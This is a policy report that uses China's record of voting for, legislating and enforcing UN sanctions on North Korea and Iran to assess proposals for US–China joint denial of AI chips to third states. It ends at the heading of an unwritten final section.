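# China's enforcement of UN sanctions on North Korea and Iran as evidence for joint denial of AI chips

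## UN weapons sanctions and the proposal to deny AI chips jointly

Since 2006 the United Nations Security Council has required every country to keep nuclear and missile technology from North Korea. It imposed a similar duty for Iran the same year and lifted most of it in 2016 under a nuclear deal. Council members have disagreed since September 2025 over whether that duty is back in force. Much of the enforcement falls to China, which is North Korea's neighbour and main trading partner and the largest buyer of Iranian oil. For twenty years other governments have pressed China to police its own firms, ports and banks so that weapons technology does not reach North Korea or Iran, both of which are on good terms with China.

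Some strategists in the United States now want an arrangement comparable to the UN weapons sanctions for AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run advanced AI models. An arrangement in which rival suppliers each stop a technology from reaching agreed third parties is a form of joint denial. It needs co-enforcers, which are states that police their own exporters, and agreement on the target states, which are the countries to be denied the technology. Nobody has tried such an arrangement between Washington and Beijing for AI chips, so evidence of whether Beijing would enforce one has to come from other cases. The sanctions on North Korea and Iran provide the longest record of China enforcing, or failing to enforce, this kind of restriction.

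### What the proposals ask of China

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, contains the best-known version of the proposal to deny AI chips jointly. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. In their strategy, the great powers deter one another from any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, while competing economically and militarily. The paper treats joint denial separately, as part of nonproliferation, which aims to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", defined as "terrorist groups and small pariah states".

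The nonproliferation chapter begins by comparing AI chips to uranium. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which is scarce and physical, so governments can count and guard it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that chips play the same part in AI. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests, and they point out that a chip, unlike an algorithm, is a physical object that can be located.

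The paper then proposes several layers of control. A seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Officials would visit to check that the chips are at the licensed site, with help from tamper-evident cameras inside data centres and satellite images that reveal undeclared data centres. Firms that divert chips would face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments. The chips could also carry firmware that uses signal delays to estimate their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and switches off key functions in the wrong country. The paper concedes that these controls would not stop all smuggling, but they are meant to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers deliver.

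The chapter first presents China as a destination for smuggled chips, with the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and illegally reroutes them to China. It presents China as a possible partner only briefly, at the end of the discussion of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues write that if the United States begins to treat advanced chips like fissile material, it may encourage China to do the same. They compare this to Washington wanting Russia to keep track of its uranium, since nobody gains when such materials go missing. Their precedent is the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure weapons material in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. In these pages, they do not name any state to which China would have to deny chips or specify who would check on Chinese sellers.

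The Nunn–Lugar precedent fits only half of the proposal, which is to keep chips from both terrorists and "small pariah states". Nunn–Lugar helped a government guard its own stocks against thieves, and Beijing plausibly has a similar interest in keeping chips from terrorists. The pariah states would presumably include North Korea, with which China has had a defence treaty since 1961. A shared interest in refusing sales to a friendly government would still have to be demonstrated, and the sanctions record bears mainly on this half of the proposal.

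A treaty would give China a different role. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article III of the NPT bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that lack safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Similarly, members of the chips agreement would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to a country until a new International AI Agency had found that it complied with safeguards on advanced AI.

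Belfield envisions this developing from existing American export controls in four phases. Members would first give each chip an identity number and log its transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. They would then add random audits and a chain of custody that makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. In the third phase, they would add security features to the chips, and in the fourth, they would withhold chips from any state that stays outside. This threat would be effective because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long.

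This plan does not require China's help. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control, but only one to three companies for many steps in making AI chips, based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A small group of friendly states could therefore run the agreement. China's purchases would be restricted at first, but it could regain access to advanced chips if it accepted verification. Belfield acknowledges that China might find this antagonistic, and that other states might resent a two-tier system, as many resent the one under the NPT.

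The proposal depends little on China's reliability as long as Chinese chipmakers have few advanced chips to sell abroad. In September 2024, Belfield thought Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. Once Chinese chipmakers have advanced chips to export, a supplier outside the agreement can undo it. The choice is then between competing with Chinese exports and persuading China to restrict them.

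Other papers outline arrangements with wider membership. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers security hardware that would let a chip's owner prove how the chip is being used. Members of a future agreement could restrict the spread of AI capabilities to non-members, and use this hardware to verify that chips sold outside the group, or to risky buyers inside it, are not being used maliciously. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a much broader purpose, would require each party to submit a register of its large chip clusters within 120 days and give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips at home or abroad. No sanctions resolution has required China to disclose so much about its own industry.

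Diplomacy between the US and China has stayed well short of jointly denying chips. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful AI models from non-state actors, a step that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) welcomed. In September the American side proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents, but it kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). By November the agenda had grown to include testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Denying chips to third countries does not feature in these accounts.

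China and the US can still agree on a goal for a target state. After the September summit in Washington, both said that Iran should honour its stated commitment not to develop nuclear weapons (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). UN sanctions are the means of turning such a goal into work for customs officers and banks.

### How a UN sanction takes effect

A UN sanctions resolution needs votes in favour from nine of the Security Council's fifteen members. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. An abstention is not a veto, so a permanent member that dislikes a measure can let it pass without endorsing it. China has therefore at least consented to every UN sanction on North Korea or Iran.

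The vote creates a legal duty because all UN members must carry out what the Council "decides" under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. In Resolution 2270 of March 2016, which United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2016) reproduces, the Council decides that states shall inspect cargo going to or coming from North Korea. Elsewhere the Council only "calls upon" states to act, which is a request.

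Resolution 2375 of 2017 shows the limits of the softer wording. It calls upon states to inspect suspicious ships on the high seas with the consent of the flag state, the country whose flag the ship flies, but gives them no right to board by force. If the flag state refuses consent, it must direct the ship to a convenient port for inspection. If it does not do that either, a committee considers listing the ship, and the flag state must remove a listed ship from its register, according to the UN Security Council's summary of the measures.

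Each government must then put the duty into its own rules by listing controlled exports, banning certain imports and instructing banks. In China, the Ministry of Commerce and the customs administration often publish the trade bans in joint notices. States also report to the Council on what they have done. *SCA/6/06(9)*, a guide to the early paperwork on North Korea from the New York research organisation Security Council Report, records a request for such reports within thirty days of the first sanctions resolution.

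The Security Council committee that supervises the sanctions on North Korea, named after Resolution 1718, has the same fifteen members as the Council. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, not just the five that have a veto in the Council. The committee lists people, companies and ships for sanctions, rules on exemptions and looks into reported breaches. According to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018), proposals are circulated in writing and pass if no member objects within five working days. A member can also place a hold on a proposal, normally for no more than six months, with a possible extension of three.

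Resolution 2270 listed 31 ships of Ocean Maritime Management, a North Korean shipping firm, and the Philippines promptly impounded one of them, the *Jin Teng*. According to *From Paper to Practice* (Berger, 2016), China soon insisted that the UN sanctions committee remove four ships, including the *Jin Teng*, from the list because nobody could prove their ties to the firm. Berger also relays a report that Beijing threatened to withhold cooperation on other matters. This may have been obstruction, or a reasonable demand for evidence after a hurried negotiation. Either way, China reopened the list after the Philippines had already acted on it.

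The committee relied on a Panel of Experts to investigate and report breaches. Resolution 1874 created the North Korea panel in 2009 with seven members, and Resolution 2094 raised the number to eight (UN Security Council, 2018). The panel worked under the committee's direction until April 2024, when its mandate lapsed after a Russian veto. The experts could request information, and they could travel where governments let them, but they had no power to search warehouses or seize containers.

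The UN has no police force to enforce its sanctions. The Security Council could in theory punish a state that neglects to enforce them, but China would veto any attempt to punish China. Enforcement therefore depends on whoever controls the relevant port, which for North Korean trade is usually China. Berger found that the vast majority of North Korea's sea, air and land trade goes first to China. In 2009 South African authorities seized North Korean arms bound for the Republic of Congo. A North Korean-controlled company had booked the containers onto a foreign ship at the Chinese port of Dalian, where officials had the first opportunity to open them.

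Sanctions on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses, are harder to enforce than sanctions on arms, which are easy to recognise when a container is inspected. Berger describes a businessman in China with North Korean links who tried to buy high-tech cameras in Britain and pass them on for a drone programme. The resolutions cover such goods partly through lists and partly through a "catch-all" clause, which requires a state to block any item that it determines could contribute to a banned programme. The exporting state makes that judgement, so a government that does not look closely at buyers will rarely find grounds to block a sale and can still maintain that it has complied. AI chips would also be dual-use goods, because the same processor can be used in a hospital or a weapons laboratory.

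Governments that find the UN measures too weak add unilateral sanctions, which need no Security Council decision. Japan, South Korea and the United States all did so after North Korea's nuclear test of January 2016. Secondary sanctions penalise foreign firms or banks for dealing with a sanctioned party. The United States can cut a Chinese bank off from dollar payments for moving a North Korean trader's money. Beijing rejects such penalties as illegitimate, but Chinese banks need dollars. This makes China's enforcement record harder to interpret, because outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese bank that closes a North Korean account is obeying the Security Council or protecting its access to dollar payments.

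### What China voted for

China voted for every main sanctions resolution on North Korea or Iran. The last column shows the votes for and against, and any abstentions.

| Resolution | Year | Main new duty on states | China's vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **North Korea** | | | |
| 1718 | 2006 | Block nuclear, missile and heavy-weapons goods and luxury goods; freeze listed assets | For (15–0) |
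| 1874 | 2009 | Extend the arms embargo to almost all weapons | For (15–0) |
| 2094 | 2013 | Block finance and bulk cash that could aid banned programmes; inspect suspect cargo | For (15–0) |
| 2270 | 2016 | Inspect all cargo; restrict coal and iron purchases; stop aviation fuel sales | For (15–0) |
| 2321 | 2016 | Cap coal purchases; stop buying copper, nickel, silver and zinc | For (15–0) |
| 2371 | 2017 | Stop buying any coal, iron, lead or seafood | For (15–0) |
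| 2375 | 2017 | Stop buying textiles; close joint ventures; cap refined oil sales | For (15–0) |
| 2397 | 2017 | Lower the refined oil cap to 500,000 barrels a year; stop machinery sales; send workers home within 24 months | For (15–0) |
| **Iran** | | | |
| 1737 | 2006 | Block goods for uranium enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water and missiles; freeze listed assets | For (15–0) |
| 1747 | 2007 | Buy no arms from Iran; freeze further assets | For (15–0) |
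| 1803 | 2008 | Block more dual-use goods; bar listed people from travel | For (14–0, 1 abstention) |
| 1929 | 2010 | Sell Iran no tanks, combat aircraft, warships or missile systems | For (12–2, 1 abstention) |
| 2231 | 2015 | Apply the nuclear deal's limits in place of earlier sanctions, with a "snapback" procedure to restore them | For (15–0) |

The North Korean sanctions in the table expanded in response to nuclear and missile tests. Up to 2013, states mostly had to act when they had reason to think a transaction would help a weapons programme. Berger observes that with Resolution 2270 the Council began to restrict ordinary trade, such as minerals, partly as punishment. This increased the burden of compliance far more for China than for anyone else, since most of the trade was with China. The resolutions on Iran stayed more focused on weapons, and none required China to stop buying Iranian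 oil.

China's thirteen votes in favour of sanctions look like a strong record, and it supported Resolution 1929 when Brazil and Turkey voted against it. China also helped draft Resolution 2270. The meeting record, UN Security Council (2016), lists China among the votes in favour, and Ukraine's delegate thanked the United States and China after the vote for drafting the text. Liu Jieyi, China's representative, called the resolution a starting point for easing tension on the peninsula and said that progress would depend on renewed talks. Beijing was presenting the sanctions as a way back to negotiation, whereas the United States hoped that pressure would force North Korea to disarm.

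But a state that helps write a rule can also make it easier for itself to follow. Washington drafted Resolution 2270 and showed it to Beijing, and for several weeks little happened. China then proposed fewer amendments than the Americans had expected, and the two quickly settled the text. The resulting resolution exempted coal purchases for "livelihood" purposes, a term it did not define. Berger expected China to use the missing definition as cover when it wanted to keep buying. A vote for the resolution therefore does not show whether a government meant to enforce the rule or had first made sure it would not need to.

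### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who disagree about China's reliability are often talking about different acts. The simplest is voting for a rule, and the table leaves little room for dispute about how China voted. Writing the rule into national law is a separate step, which can be checked in ministry notices, control lists and orders to banks. A government can vote for a ban at the UN and then publish no domestic rule, or publish one that is narrower than the ban it voted for.

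Enforcement means acting on actual goods and money, as when customs officers turn back a lorry, a bank closes an account, or a court sends a trader to prison. The evidence for it comes from trade figures, seizures and prosecutions, and is patchier than the evidence for votes and laws because successful smuggling leaves few traces. Letting others check means that foreign or UN investigators can ask for shipping papers, get answers, visit sites and publish what they find. This is separate from enforcement, since a country might enforce a rule strictly but refuse all inspection out of pride or secrecy, or admit inspectors and do little about what they report.

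In the weeks after Resolution 2270, which China had voted for, unnamed traders and bankers told journalists that Chinese border posts were screening more cargo and turning North Korean ships away, and that banks had received new directives. China's Foreign Ministry denied that the country had decided to turn away every North Korean ship. According to Berger, Beijing had let sanctioned North Korean firms keep offices open on its territory over the previous decade and had largely failed to act on intelligence from others. Berger predicted that enforcement would come and go depending on North Korea's behaviour. He made the prediction in May 2016, before the four strictest resolutions in the table, so later events tested it.

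For AI chips, some of these acts would count more than others. Signing an agreement between Washington and Beijing would correspond to the UN vote. The licences would need a basis in Chinese law. The site visits and cameras in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme would count as enforcement if Chinese officials ran them, and as outside checking if Americans or an international agency could see the results. Without such access, Washington would have to judge Chinese enforcement largely from its own intelligence and whatever figures Beijing chose to publish.

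## Three readings of China's record

Diplomats, former UN investigators and academics have drawn different conclusions about China from much the same votes, trade figures and smuggling cases. The Chinese government says it strictly carries out Security Council resolutions. Its harshest critics believe that it votes for sanctions and then shields the people who break them. Other scholars believe that it enforces sanctions when doing so serves its interests and eases off when it does not.

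### Beijing's account

In August 2017 the Security Council banned purchases of North Korean coal, iron, lead and seafood. Two days later Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told a regional security meeting in Manila that China would lose the most from the resolution because of its traditional economic ties with North Korea, but would still implement it "fully and strictly". Fortune (2017) reported that the ban could cut North Korea's $3 billion in annual export revenue by a third. Wang's claim about China's losses is hard to dispute, because China was the main buyer of those exports and its importers had to find other suppliers, while American firms had almost no trade with North Korea to give up.

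Chinese diplomats also say that pressure is only useful if it leads to talks. According to China Daily, Geng Shuang, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, told the Council in March 2024 that sanctions are a means and should serve denuclearisation, negotiations and a political settlement. Geng said harsh sanctions had worsened both the confrontation and the living conditions of North Koreans, and called it counterproductive to keep increasing them "blindly". CGTN's *China warns against tightening of sanctions against DPRK* (2024) also covers the speech.

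The resolutions give this argument some support. Their stated aims include North Korea's return to the Six-Party Talks, the negotiations that China began hosting in 2003 with the two Koreas, Japan, Russia and the United States. A government that takes this aim seriously can vote for sanctions after a nuclear test and ask to ease them once talks begin, without contradicting itself. It can also object when others keep tightening sanctions and offer no talks.

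But in March 2023 Geng added a condition that Wang did not mention, saying that China supports the resolutions and the sanctions committee's work as long as they do not harm people's livelihoods (China Daily, 2023). The resolutions let the committee, not individual governments, decide on humanitarian exemptions. If a North Korean town depends on a coal mine near the Chinese border, a customs officer cannot both strictly enforce the coal ban and protect the town's livelihood.

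China stated some of its reservations openly. When it voted for the first UN sanctions on North Korea in 2006, its representative told the Security Council that China did not approve of inspecting cargo to or from the country. The Asan Forum's *China's Interests, Actors, and the Implementation of Sanctions against North Korea* cites this as a reason to doubt China's commitment. China could reply that the 2006 text called upon states to inspect cargo but did not require it, and that other members knew before the vote that China would be slow to comply with this request.

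Beijing's view of the law also leaves it with fewer breaches to answer for. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, opposes "illegal sanctions" on Iran and rejects attempts to replace the UN as the place where states settle such matters. If only the Security Council can impose sanctions, a Chinese refinery that ignores an American blacklist has broken no rule that China accepted. Much of what American officials call evasion, especially the purchase of Iranian oil, is therefore not evasion in Beijing's view.

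The white paper blames "a certain country", plainly the United States, for much of the damage to arms control. It cites the American withdrawal from two missile treaties with Moscow and objects to the plan to supply Australia with submarine reactors and weapons-grade uranium as a double standard. It urges the parties in Korea to give up "aggressive deterrence and coercion" and restart talks. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, makes a related argument about Iran. It argues that the United States eroded Chinese and Russian trust in any American commitment to cooperate on nonproliferation by leaving the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018 and bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

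China can also point to its record under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds nearly every country, including the United States. By the end of 2024 China had received 701 on-site inspections under the convention, more than any other member, and 508 of them were at civilian factories. This suggests that Beijing does not object to all outside checks, but the inspections concern China's own chemical industry and are little evidence of how closely it watches exports to North Korea.

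The claim that China enforces sanctions to bring about denuclearisation has become harder to defend. In March 2024 Geng still named denuclearisation as a goal that sanctions should serve. The white paper's passage on Korea, published twenty months later, lists peace, stability and prosperity on the peninsula as goals and does not mention denuclearisation. If the omission means that China no longer seeks denuclearisation, the claim is much weaker.

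### The sceptics' account

Aaron Arnold served on the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea and later worked on sanctions at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. In RUSI's *China supported sanctions on North Korea's nuclear program* (2023), an excerpt from an Associated Press report, Arnold calls the links between China and sanctions evasion overwhelming and finds it "very hard to say it's not intentional". He infers that a government with China's resources would not miss so many smugglers for so long by accident.

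The amount of smuggling that passes through China has to be judged against China's share of North Korea's trade. Gordon Chang (2025), in *China's Violation of Sanctions Vis-à-Vis North Korea*, puts that share at 95 per cent before the recent arms deals with Russia. With a share that large, most smuggling would pass through Chinese ports, firms and banks even if Chinese officials were as diligent as anyone else. The authorities' response to reports about particular traders would be better evidence of intent.

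Chang, an American writer on China and North Korea, also tries to establish intent, but from China's system of government. Chang argues that Xi Jinping has built a near-total surveillance state and that the Communist Party demands obedience from officials, companies and banks. The leadership must therefore either know what happens at its most sensitive borders or have chosen not to know, and Chang concludes that in either case it approves of the illicit trade. When the foreign ministry said in July 2024 that China had been implementing the resolutions "in good faith", Chang responded that China almost flaunts its violations.

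Chang also argues that China has a motive. Xi has little reason to help with any American project during a period of intense rivalry, and Kim Jong Un causes trouble for the United States and its allies in Asia, with drawbacks that Beijing finds tolerable. Chang cites other analysts with similar views. Joshua Stanton, an American sanctions specialist, describes China as a "safe haven" for North Korea's prohibited business. Wu Yang of the Committee for Human Rights in North Korea, a research group in Washington, accuses China of helping smugglers at sea by harassing the foreign ships and aircraft that look for them.

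If banks and companies are all arms of one state, penalties on single firms will not work, because the state can move the business elsewhere. In 2017 the US Treasury acted against the small Bank of Dandong, and Chang believes Beijing then shifted the prohibited transactions to China's four largest banks. Chang therefore wants Washington to sanction every Chinese bank and corporation as though they were a single organisation.

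American governments have not gone so far. In July 2024 the Treasury sanctioned five Chinese entities and six people for supplying North Korea's missile and space programmes, which amounts to accusing particular suppliers. Chang complains that successive administrations have wrongly treated Chinese companies as independent of the state. A more modest position is common among American sceptics, and it does not require proof that anyone in Beijing ordered the sanctions breaches. The Quincy Institute summarises it as the belief that Russia and China police the targets of nuclear sanctions inadequately, so Washington should not constrain itself in agreements with them.

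Chang's argument is weakest where it infers what the state approves from what it could know. Some of Chang's own evidence does not fit that inference well. In 2024 Chinese customs officers at several crossings in Jilin province made traders remove the springs from mattresses and the zips from other goods, because a strict official interpretation of the sanctions covered the metal. Inspections also became rigorous at Dandong, the busiest crossing, and the trade moved to parts of Jilin where inspectors ignored it. Chang thinks the strict crossings do not matter as long as others stayed open. But a leadership that simply wanted goods to flow would have had no reason for such strict inspections. Uneven local policing would explain why some crossings were strict and others stayed open. So would a decision to put mild pressure on North Korea while relations were poor.

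It is also hard to say what evidence would change Chang's mind. Chang accepts that China was willing to work with other countries in 2006, when it let the first sanctions pass, but interprets its leading role in the Six-Party Talks as a way to protect the Kim family from effective action. If lax enforcement counts as proof of the claim and any enforcement is dismissed as a cover, China's record cannot refute it. Chang even suggests that Beijing may have masterminded North Korea's arms sales to Russia, mainly on the grounds that it had the means and the motive. Arnold's version is more modest and easier to test, since better Chinese action against known smugglers would count against it.

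### A conditional partner

*Getting China to Enforce Sanctions on North Korea*, written by Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Jun in 2013 after North Korea's third nuclear test, starts with the mismatch between the governments that push for sanctions and the one that has to enforce them. The United States and South Korea felt most threatened by the weapons and wanted the harshest measures. Enforcement depended on China, which was less alarmed by the weapons and more alarmed that sanctions might bring down the regime. They also note Beijing's long-standing dislike of interfering in other governments and its complicated bureaucracy.

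They trace two changes of course that follow from these interests. From 2003 China hosted talks and became more willing to press North Korea, and in 2006 it condemned the first nuclear test in language it usually reserved for enemies. The approach faded because North Korea did not disarm. By 2009 Kim Jong Il was ill, an untested son was about to succeed him, and Beijing had begun to value North Korea more as a buffer against the United States. After that year's nuclear test, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Jun report, the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, voted 5–4 to keep supporting North Korea. Accounts of votes in closed meetings deserve caution, but if this one is accurate, one changed vote would have reversed the decision, which does not suggest a settled plan to shield North Korea whatever it did.

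The ban on luxury goods shows how China could fail to fully enforce a resolution without openly defying it. Resolution 1718 let each state define which luxuries it could no longer sell to North Korea. By 2013 China had published no list for its customs officers. The US Congressional Research Service concluded that China was clearly not enforcing the ban, because it had exported more than $50 million of such goods in one month. The Asan Forum notes that China did not regard a ski lift as a luxury, whereas Canada put snowmobiles on its list. Gifts and entertainment help the Kim family keep the elite loyal, so a narrow definition of luxuries served China's interest in a stable neighbour.

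Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Jun expected lukewarm enforcement to continue after 2013, but they proposed ways to improve it. Governments could treat sanctions as a way to make weapons technology harder to get, rather than to force a change of policy. The United States could balance pressure with cooperation to calm Chinese fears of instability. It could also convince China that continued weak enforcement would bring more unilateral sanctions that hurt Chinese interests. This last suggestion assumes that Beijing responds to pressure, as does Chang's proposal to sanction every Chinese bank. Their disagreement with Chang is therefore partly about how much pressure it takes to get China to enforce sanctions, and whether China's own interests could ever be enough without it.

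The Asan Forum study, written before the much stricter resolutions of 2016 and 2017, questions whether there is a single "China" whose intentions outsiders can discover. It lists at least seven Chinese interests. China does not want North Korea to have nuclear weapons or to collapse, and it is increasingly angry about the missile and nuclear tests. It also wants to protect an ally, keep its borders stable, look like a responsible power, and keep American forces away. Different parts of the Chinese state care most about different interests and influence policy at different stages.

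Voting publicly for UN sanctions lets China look responsible and rebuke North Korea for a test. In the sanctions committee, which works in private, China can protect the regime with little damage to its reputation. In 2015, it made clear it would not support listing people or entities close to the North Korean government, and it had reservations about the Panel of Experts' proposal to add 34 entities for their ties to the shipping firm Ocean Maritime Management.

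Any UN sanctions that ministries in Beijing leave out of domestic rules never reach customs officers. Officials in the border provinces worry about migrants and want trade for their own economies. According to a 2012 survey that The Asan Forum cites, firms with fewer than 100 employees and less than $12 million in revenue handled most of the cross-border trade. Any central government would find it hard to supervise all of them. But local governments helped organise a trade fair at Dandong in October 2014, and several companies that the Panel of Experts had named took part. Officials who can invite these companies to a fair can presumably also warn them or exclude them.

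The two studies explain China's uneven enforcement differently. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Jun argue that the leadership weighs costs and benefits, and that outsiders can change the calculation. According to the Asan Forum study, part of the unevenness comes from how the state works and would persist even if the leadership sincerely wanted to enforce sanctions. Anyone designing a chip agreement would need to know how much each contributes, because threatening China's banks might change a decision in Beijing but would not add staff to a provincial customs office.

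An interest-based explanation can also be too flexible. With seven interests to choose from, a scholar can find one to fit whatever China did. The explanation becomes useful when scholars specify beforehand which interest will prevail. The suggestion that unilateral sanctions would improve enforcement met that standard, and it can be tested against China's trade cuts of 2017, which came amid strong American pressure.

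A Quincy Institute brief applies similar reasoning to the period since then. According to the brief, China was once critical to the pressure on North Korea, though reluctant to use extreme coercion. From 2018 China increasingly called for sanctions relief, and it now acts as a spoiler. It also drew closer to Iran and now imports more than twice as much Iranian oil as it did before 2020. The brief argues that China could return to cooperation out of self-interest, because the spread of nuclear weapons might lead American allies near China to build their own. But the same danger existed while China was becoming a spoiler, so the argument needs a reason why it would matter more to China now.

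### When rivals gain from denying others

"Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime" (2015), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union backed the NPT. Although hostile to each other, the two powers denied nuclear weapons to third parties, including their own friends.

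One familiar explanation of the treaty is that it is a grand bargain, in which most states willingly give up nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. The other is that it is a cartel, in which the superpowers force everyone else to go without. Coe and Vaynman argue that each is incomplete. Some states will want the bomb whatever the others do, so the superpowers have to coerce them. But coercion takes substantial resources, and the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply voluntarily and leave few holdouts. The two powers must also act together. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of scholarly reviews, explain that this lets them share the burden of enforcement and keeps either power from exploiting the other's restraint.

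A simplified version of the problem, using this report's own symbols, shows where the danger of exploitation comes from. Suppose each of two rival powers has a friendly state that wants a dangerous technology. A power that supplies its friend gains *g* because the friend becomes a stronger ally, but loses *h* because the friend becomes harder to control. It loses *r* if its rival's friend gets the technology. One power's results are as follows.

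| | Rival denies its own friend | Rival supplies its own friend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Deny own friend** | 0 | −*r* |
| **Supply own friend** | *g* − *h* | *g* − *h* − *r* |

If *g* = 3, *h* = 1 and *r* = 4, each power ends up with −2 when both supply their friends, so both would prefer that neither did. But a power that supplies its friend while the other holds back gets +2. Each is therefore tempted to cheat, and a promise to hold back is worth little unless each can watch or punish the other. If *h* rises from 1 to 5, supplying a friend does a power more harm than good, whatever its rival does. Each power then denies the technology out of self-interest and has little reason to cheat.

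Coe and Vaynman's history resembles a rise in *h*. Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting certain allies have nuclear weapons. Then France became a difficult member of NATO, and China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, was already quarrelling with Moscow. The superpowers saw how a nuclear-armed ally could disrupt an alliance and became more willing to accept the burdens of enforcement. After that they colluded in negotiating the NPT, pressing states to join, and responding to suspicious nuclear activity. Coe and Vaynman find support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and they conclude that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

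US-Soviet cooperation has been called "collusion" because the two powers often reached their understandings in private, sometimes disguised them, and acted at the expense of other states. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, which uses declassified American documents, describes extensive cooperation in which the two sides shared sensitive intelligence, worked out rules for nuclear exports and met regularly to discuss each other's concerns. States without nuclear weapons complained about these dealings.

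Leopoldo Nuti, an Italian historian who reviews the article in the collection, doubts the explanation. Nuti thinks the Soviet Union cared most about keeping the bomb from West Germany, and that the Soviet ability to strike the United States changed American policy. Nuti also argues that both superpowers made exceptions when something else mattered more. Moscow was annoyed when India criticised the NPT in 1967 and 1968, because West Germany might follow India's example. But Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, because India was a useful balance to China. Washington made a similar exception for Pakistan. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, said the Americans still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

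China's allowances for a useful neighbour are much like these exceptions, which the United States and the Soviet Union made within a regime that still held back the spread of nuclear weapons. Critics who expect complete consistency from Beijing are holding it to a higher standard than the superpowers met.

Julia Macdonald, another of the reviewers, asks whether China would share the Soviet desire to collude. Coe and Vaynman built their model for two superpowers, and it does not settle the question. North Korea is a fair approximation of the friend in the table. Its weapons impose a substantial *h* on China, because they bring more American forces to the region and give South Korea and Japan reasons to want their own. But much of China's *g* comes from North Korea's survival as a buffer, and denying weapons parts does not threaten that survival the way cutting off coal revenue might. On this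 reasoning, China should be more willing to enforce bans on weapons technology than bans on ordinary trade.

### What each account implies for AI chips

Someone who accepts Beijing's account would expect China to honour a chip agreement it had helped write and that bound both sides equally. Negotiating the agreement would be the hard part. The white paper accuses a handful of countries of using nonproliferation as a pretext to cut supply chains and restrict developing countries' peaceful use of technology. China would probably refuse to enforce an American blacklist while American controls still kept the best chips from China. It would want the UN, or at least a body in which it had an equal voice, to decide which states to deny. It would also want a way to relax the rules if a target state entered talks. If Washington abandoned part of the bargain, as it did with Iran in 2018, Beijing would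 consider its own obligations weakened.

The sceptics, by contrast, would expect China to sign an agreement readily but enforce it poorly. Chinese officials would announce strict controls and perhaps prosecute a few small traders, while chips continued to reach North Korea through front companies that the authorities claimed not to know about. The agreement could then leave the United States worse off than having none, if it relaxed its own export controls or surveillance in exchange for Chinese promises. Chang thinks only penalties on the whole Chinese economy would change this. If the United States were ready to impose them, it would have little need for China's voluntary cooperation.

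If China is a conditional partner, its cooperation on denying AI chips would depend on the target and on its relations with Washington. Beijing would probably cooperate most readily in keeping chips from terrorists, whom it also fears. Its cooperation on North Korea would be less certain. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Jun advise using sanctions to make technology scarce rather than to force a change of policy. This advice fits AI chips well, because a lack of advanced processors would not cause North Korea to collapse, and fear of collapse is China's strongest reason for limiting its enforcement of coal and oil sanctions. Enforcement might still weaken whenever relations with the United States deteriorated, and small brokers might evade it even when relations were good.

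The table of payoffs is less encouraging for the proposal. Moscow gained from its restraint because the same treaty kept the bomb from West Germany. But the states most often named as targets for chip denial, such as North Korea and Iran, are on good terms with China and hostile to the United States. Unless Washington also withholds chips from some state that Beijing fears, China avoids no harm by joining, and its *r* is close to zero. It would then deny chips to North Korea only if *h* exceeded *g*, meaning that it already wanted to. Otherwise, Washington would have to change China's calculation by offering it better access to American technology or by credibly threatening Chinese banks.

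### Five points in dispute

The three accounts differ on five matters that evidence can help to settle.

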